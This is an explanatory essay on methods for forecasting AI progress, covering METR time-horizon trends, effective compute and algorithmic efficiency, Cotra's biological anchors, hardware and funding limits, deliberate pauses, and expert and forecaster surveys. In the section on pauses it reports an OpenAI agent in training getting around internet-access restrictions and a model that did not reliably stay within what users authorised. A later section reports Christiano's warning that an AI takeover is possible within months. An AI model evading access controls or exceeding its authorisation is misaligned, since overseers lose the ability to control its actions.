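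A small change in one measurement can move the forecast date by more than a year. Suppose that AI's contribution grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. The part above 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7, so it doubled every 3.3 months. If that continued, AI would be making progress ten times as fast by about November 2027. If the November figure was really 1.4, the low end of what METR's interval implies, the part above 1 doubled in six months, and the tenfold speed-up would not arrive until early 2029, fifteen months later.

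Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking that measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about the trend, thinks the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His reading is more defensible than the group's. METR's report is good evidence that progress has sped up, but two periods of growth are too few to show how quickly it is accelerating. The group's earlier grading of *AI 2027* is also a reason for caution, since it put progress on measurable quantities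 at about 65%, later 75%, of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

### How extrapolation fails

A trend can appear to stop because the tests have run out of hard tasks. When this happens, the best models fail only a few tasks, the top of the margin of error rises sharply, and small scoring decisions change the result by large factors. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed all these signs. If a trend appears to stop for this reason, other measures with harder tasks should still be rising.

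On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated time-horizon chart in a post by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks far longer than any in the original, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A forecaster should now start from the new estimates instead of the 16 hours used above, but should not join them to the old series without comparing models tested on both suites, since a change of tasks can look like a jump in capability. The new horizons are also not necessarily more exact, even with longer tasks in the suite, because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

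A trend can also continue on a test while progress on the work people care about lags behind. METR's new suite gives some evidence of this. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, which is harder to train by reinforcement learning than coding or mathematics.

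Naam argues that inside AI companies, the real tasks AI can handle are far shorter than benchmark scores predict. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from METR timing a generally skilled programmer, when an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

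If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by only 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Starting in October 2026, that would take until late 2029 at four months per doubling, but until late 2032 at eight. The company data have problems too. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for vague instructions and faulty tools, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, these figures are a serious objection to dates for the automation of AI research that come from benchmarks alone.

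The third danger is that the method behind a trend is close to its limit. The evidence would be slower percentage growth on several measures that still have room for improvement, together with smaller gains for each increase in training or spending. A slowdown on one benchmark is not enough, because scores may be near the maximum. By the time the slowdown is clear on a chart, a forecast made from the earlier trend may be far too optimistic. A new method can also restore the old rate before anyone has confirmed the slowdown.

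Finally, companies or governments may decide to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's 2026 call for a voluntary slowdown of frontier development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A slowdown would lengthen the gaps between records, and earlier measurements would not predict it. AI Futures explicitly assumes no slowdown in its dates, so a forecaster who accepts its analysis of the trend but thinks a slowdown is likely should expect the milestones later than the group does.

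## Forecasting from compute, money and other inputs

A forecaster can predict the inputs to AI and infer capability from them, instead of extending a capability trend. The main inputs are chips, electricity, money, data and researchers' work. Some are visible years ahead, because a company has to order chips and build a data centre before it can train a much larger model. A forecaster who follows them may notice a coming slowdown before it appears in benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, concludes that trends in compute and investment are useful for predicting AI progress. It also recommends that independent researchers test the influential models built on those trends.

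### Effective compute

Training compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Forecasters therefore combine two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

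Algorithmic efficiency is the compute needed to reach a given capability with the methods of a reference year, divided by the compute needed with newer methods. If efficiency has tripled since the reference year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a capability that would have required 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the older methods. The term is slightly misleading because it usually includes the effect of better training data.

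The growth rates multiply too. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold gain then takes log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and a tenfold gain takes about 15 months.

The forecaster still has to decide how much effective compute a milestone requires. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to set the amount needed for an automated coder, so its forecast combined an input trend with a capability trend.

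### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The best-known low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

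L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and looked for the growth rates that best matched 231 real models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, slightly less than a threefold gain per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with an estimate from the price of running openly available models. For the same score on a science test, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, not counting the effect of cheaper hardware.

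Ho and colleagues got about 6 times a year from the capability scores in their combined index. They assumed that for models built in the same way,

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the whole range runs from 1 to 50.

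The highest figures come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of several capability levels, the author tracked how the smallest training run known to have reached that level shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The rate was 2-fold for one level and 30,000-fold for another, so the average depends heavily on the weights. A critic suspected that two inefficiently trained models had produced the result, but leaving them out kept the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44.

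This analysis measures how quickly others can catch up with a capability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and the calculation leaves out the larger model's compute. The 16 to 60 range is therefore useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread, but it is probably too high for the frontier. The Epoch AI article's guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

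| Efficiency gain per year | Months to a thousandfold gain in effective compute, if compute grows 5 times a year | The same, if compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 31 | 46 |
| 6 times | 24 | 33 |
| 16 times | 19 | 24 |
| 60 times | 15 | 17 |

If compute grows fivefold a year and the requirement comes from a separate source, such as an estimate of the brain's computation, the choice of estimate for efficiency growth moves the date by 16 months. If the forecaster instead works out the requirement from recent AI progress, the estimate largely cancels out, because faster efficiency growth also means that each past gain in capability took more effective compute. The estimate then matters mainly when compute growth slows. In that case, a 12-month wait becomes 18 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, but only 14 if it grows 60-fold.

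These sums treat compute and efficiency as independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. The paper attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this one design change. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from one old idea whose benefit increases as training runs grow, in which case slower compute growth would also slow efficiency growth. But the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the extrapolated scale, and they did not directly test better data, which may explain much of the recent progress.

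### The biological anchors report

The most influential forecast from inputs was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". Most started from the computation in a human brain and varied the length of the training tasks. The most extreme used all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors, projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, and estimated when that would be enough to train the system. Her median estimate was around 2050.

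Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which put her median around 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and thought training on short tasks might be enough to reach it.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it tripled. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates on a log scale. It matters so much because the forecast involved such a large increase in compute. An increase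 of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and 12 years at the actual rate.

Cotra's main source for efficiency was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the study probably underestimated progress. AlexNet's performance is an easy target that old methods can reach with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. On a harder target, old methods might need enormously more compute, and the savings would look larger. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other part of the model.

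With the corrected growth rates, Tom Davidson's later version of the model predicts AGI in 2030. The new data test only how fast inputs have grown, so this result is not evidence that 2030 is right. Nobody has shown that a brain's worth of computation is the right requirement. Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, partly because it used single values for growth rates that were very uncertain.

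### Chips, power, money and data

The supply of new chips may already be growing too slowly for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the largest training run grows 5 times a year while new capacity grows 2.5 times, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. A run that takes 2% of new capacity today would take 64% after five years. Developers can delay the limit by training for longer or diverting chips from customers, but the two growth rates eventually have to converge. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, together they produce a tenfold gain in about 14 months.

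Some companies can outpace the average for a while. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Chip supply can also jump. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

Counting only operations per second understates the growth in capacity for running AI agents, because chips that run agents often spend their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year by an Epoch index that includes memory and connections between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Fast memory may be a bottleneck, because only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of it.

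Electric power limits where companies can build data centres and how soon. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January. A data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. It needs 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost about $35 billion. A site ten times as large with the same technology would need 11 gigawatts and cost about $350 billion. Newer chips do more computing per watt, but a site that size would still need years of work on power stations and grid connections.

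Money may become the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth would depend on investors' confidence as well as the companies' plans. If the compute used for a training run grows fivefold each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of a run rises about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would be followed three years later by one costing about $46 billion.

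The supply of text grows much more slowly than compute. To make the best use of a pretraining budget, developers increase model size and text in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of xAI's Grok 4, would use about 40 trillion tokens if all the compute went on pretraining. A run a hundred times as large would use 400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

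Developers can reuse text, have models write more of it, or use the compute for reinforcement learning instead. They already spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. Data is therefore a less rigid limit than it seemed in 2024, but good tasks are scarce where answers are hard to check. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow AI progress before 2030, and equally plausible that progress will continue at its recent pace or accelerate.

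### How much a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers improve algorithms mainly by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. Slower compute growth then hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through slower growth in efficiency. Their model reduces to a simple rule:

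future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Growth rates are compared here by their logarithms. If compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 2 times, the new rate is log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, of the old one, and a doubling time of four months lengthens to just over nine. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month would then take about 31 months instead of 14. The delay is much longer than in the earlier calculations, where efficiency kept growing at its old rate.

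The researchers applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. These dates assume a doubling time of seven months, which is out of date. At the recent doubling time of about four months, AI would reach the 50% milestone before the slowdown began, but the slowdown could still delay the harder milestones.

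As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, though the gains tapered off somewhat at the highest compute levels. This evidence is limited because it covers only two families. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Faster growth in compute for experiments, or better data, may explain that improvement. The model also leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so the delays it predicts are probably too long if that contribution is already large.

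### Pauses and pacing

Developers can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted other training of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

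The pause lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now lead Epoch's capability index.

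When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it delayed public access but not the capability, because the model already existed. A training pause can delay the capability itself, though by less than the length of the pause if researchers keep working on methods in the meantime.

A lasting change of pace matters far more. If a milestone is w months away, a pause lasts p months, and progress afterwards runs at a fraction q of its old speed, the new wait is

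p + w/q

If w is 12 months, a two-month pause alone makes the wait 14 months. If progress then runs at half speed, the wait is 26 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this kind of slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies coordinate on the speed of progress. OpenAI backed the call, but by mid-November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Bloomberg described the two companies as locked in a heated battle, with Anthropic days from its stock-market debut. The record so far supports allowing for delays of weeks or months. A longer slowdown is possible, but a forecaster has to estimate its chance from politics and further incidents.

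A forecast must therefore say whether it assumes no slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that companies agree to slow down, and that otherwise they will go as fast as they can. She gives a milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2028 if they slow down and a 50% chance if they don't. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Two forecasters with the same views could therefore publish different numbers, one giving 50% and the other 41%. Forecasters should state their assumptions about chips and money separately, because compute growth can fall even if nobody decides to slow down.

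## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasts based on trends and inputs still require a lot of judgement, such as about how capable a system must be to do a whole job. A forecaster can draw on other people's judgement through surveys of researchers, panels that answer new questions every month, or websites where anyone can post a forecast. The headline dates from all of these are easy to misread, because each date depends on the exact event in the question.

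### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey preceded most of the progress in reasoning models and agents, so its results were already old when published.

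The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption and judge what is feasible, even if no one has adopted it. Other respondents get a similar question about every occupation.

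| Survey | Researchers | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed, and the other 19 are because the predicted date moved earlier. The biggest shift was between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts also drew its 2023 sample from six venues instead of two, which may have contributed.

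Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's pairs, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. This 50% year is therefore not the year that a typical researcher names. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement. When opinion is divided, a small shift in it can also move the result by decades. Suppose that 51% of researchers are certain of 2030 and the rest are certain of 2080. The group's 50% year is 2030, but it would be 2080 if only 49% chose 2030.

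A low response rate could also bias the results. If 30% of the invited researchers expect HLMI soon and they are twice as likely to reply as the others, they will make up 46% of the respondents. AI Impacts' leader, Katja Grace, argues in the group's *FAQ* that critics underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods. A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next would distort the dates but leave most of the change between surveys intact. A changing bias is more worrying because it could distort that change too. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

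### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years when the probability of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others how probable HLMI is by fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years from now. People asked about fixed dates tend to give later forecasts, although a consistent person would give the same forecast either way. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is two to three times the change between the last two surveys. AI Impacts combines both versions each time, so the effect should mostly cancel out when its surveys are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with a survey that used only one version.

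The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger and hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should be possible no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task. But in 2024 the researchers predicted it would come 56 years after HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so this distinction explains the gap only if many respondents disregarded the instruction. Respondents who get the occupation question may instead be thinking of harder cases, because they first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

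The headline date of 2042 uses only the question about tasks, a choice Grace (2022) called a bias when she published the second survey. Similar researchers said 2098 when asked a different question, even though that question ought to have an earlier answer.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals are changing their minds, unlike a survey with new respondents each time. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

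Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

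Panellists forecast when more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The "if" matters. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, a reader has to multiply:

P(AGI by year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year, if before 2100)

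The experts' conditional chances were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines medians of separate answers, which don't represent any one person's views. But it shows that these experts put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%.

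The same panel expected much faster progress on software. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. That leaves about twenty years between eight-hour tasks and AGI. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double sixty times in that period. The experts must either expect that trend to slow drastically or think that AGI depends mostly on things time horizons don't measure.

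LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also measure how much their views change. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest given how steeply many benchmark scores rose over the same period.

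An earlier LEAP result shows how a summary can change the meaning of an answer. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. A reader objected that the organisers had misreported the answers. Panellists had predicted what share of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking it almost impossible that AI would have advanced that far.

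Some panels let members learn from one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes one that used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, its 272 experts anonymously rated the risks of AI, read their peers' reasoning and revised their ratings. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But after the first round the answers are no longer independent, so a final consensus can partly reflect one persuasive argument.

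Anyone can join the forecasting website Metaculus and change their forecasts at any time. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam, learn an old video game, and pass a conversational Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Neither question requires the system to do a person's job.

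### Comparing the headline dates

| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all desk work, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
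| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Comparing the same group's forecasts for different events gives some idea of how much the definitions matter. The dates differ by 4 years on Metaculus, 20 years among LEAP's experts and 56 years in the AI Impacts survey. For the same event, the dates from LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by only 2 or 3 years. The choice of event therefore explains much more of the spread between these headline dates than the choice between experts and superforecasters does.

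Without LEAP's condition, the experts' date moves from 2050 to about 2057, which widens the gap with Metaculus's 2032 to about 25 years. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. LEAP's definition sets a much higher bar for work, but Metaculus also attracts different people, who choose which questions to answer.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In LEAP's early results, as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. They all answered the same question,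 so most of that difference must be real disagreement about AI.

Forecasters can avoid some confusion by giving separate numbers for capability and adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written before METR's assessment of Anthropic, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. Quoting only one of these forecasts could mislead readers about how soon the author expects AI to change work.

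### Revisions after METR's report

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several well-known forecasters to revise their views. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for its main milestone into 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do, a less demanding milestone than superintelligence.

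Paul Christiano made the most alarming statements. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

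Forecasting a reasonable chance of disaster is different from forecasting a median date for AGI. Someone can put the chance of takeover within a year at 10% and still think it will probably take much longer or never happen. Mowshowitz lists several things people mean by "timelines", including when a capability first exists, when humans stop playing a real part in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mother Jones says that even most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away.

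A named person's revision is most informative when they have evidence others lack, or when they give up a position they had defended. Christiano had argued since 2018 that AI would improve gradually, so his alarm deserves attention. But he held much of this view before METR's report. Chivers (2026) quotes him in September in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". For a reader who already knows METR's findings, the November revisions mainly add each person's interpretation of them.

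They also add much less together than they seem to, because their errors are likely to be related. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, which is an illustrative figure, the answer is about 1.6. If METR's estimate is too high, all ten will tend to be wrong in the same direction. The formula applies to surveys too. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers are worth about ten independent ones, and inviting thousands more would hardly help.

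The forecasters had other influences in common. Mother Jones reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose warnings also drew attention, is married to Christiano. In October, some of the field's researchers, company staff and campaigners met at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a mood close to panic and a sense that superintelligence might be near. He quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Mowshowitz suspects that many people who revised in November were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already made public. If so, the revisions cluster in November because that is when people reconsidered the evidence, much of which was months old.

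A separate measurement would be more informative than another dozen reactions to METR's, and OpenAI published one on 18 November. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving. OpenAI had richer data than METR could publish, though it was assessing itself. Someone who moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's report should move them part of the way back, unless they think Anthropic alone will determine when the next wave arrives.

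### What the sceptics dispute

The best-known sceptics disagree with these forecasts for different reasons. In September 2026, Yann LeCun repeated his view that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. The same month, Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models could not keep learning after training. All three statements predate METR's report, and Karpathy's also predates the main advances of 2026, so they are not replies to the new evidence.

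LeCun's claim is about which methods will work, although he is often counted among those who expect slow progress. If a different architecture succeeded next year, he would be right about language models and the next wave would still come early. Marcus's objection is partly about the definition of AGI, so we can learn little from it about how much Astra can do.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a milder position that he calls "responsible AI scepticism" and associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. These sceptics accept that AI is advancing quickly and that nothing in principle prevents machines from matching people. They doubt that AI research will speed itself up as quickly as others predict, or that AI's effects will spread through society within a few years, partly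 because they think a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence.

Williams is sympathetic to the sceptical arguments but concedes that none he knows of is decisive. He also thinks the best of them dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. This seems right. The arguments give forecasters reason to put more weight on later dates, particularly for economic effects, but not to rule out early ones.

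### Who knows, and who has a stake

Wladawsky-Berger reports that leaders of frontier companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than LEAP's median expert. These leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but expectations of fast progress also help them raise money and hire staff. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun, for instance, founded a company that develops alternatives to language models.

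Academic researchers understand the methods but may not know what the companies are running. Superforecasters are practised at turning evidence into probabilities and usually have no stake in the answer, but few are AI specialists. The most neutral group isn't necessarily the most accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

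When forecasters have a stake in the answer, there is reason to ask them for evidence that others can check. An engineer's report of what an unreleased model did last week is more useful than the same engineer's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The report contains information that outsiders lack, while the forecast combines that information with the engineer's hopes, fears and personal definition of AGI.

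### Asking about the form of the next wave

Most of these projects ask when AI will reach some level, not how it will get there. LEAP has also asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The news site Cybernews asked about methods more directly in an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they were enough. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

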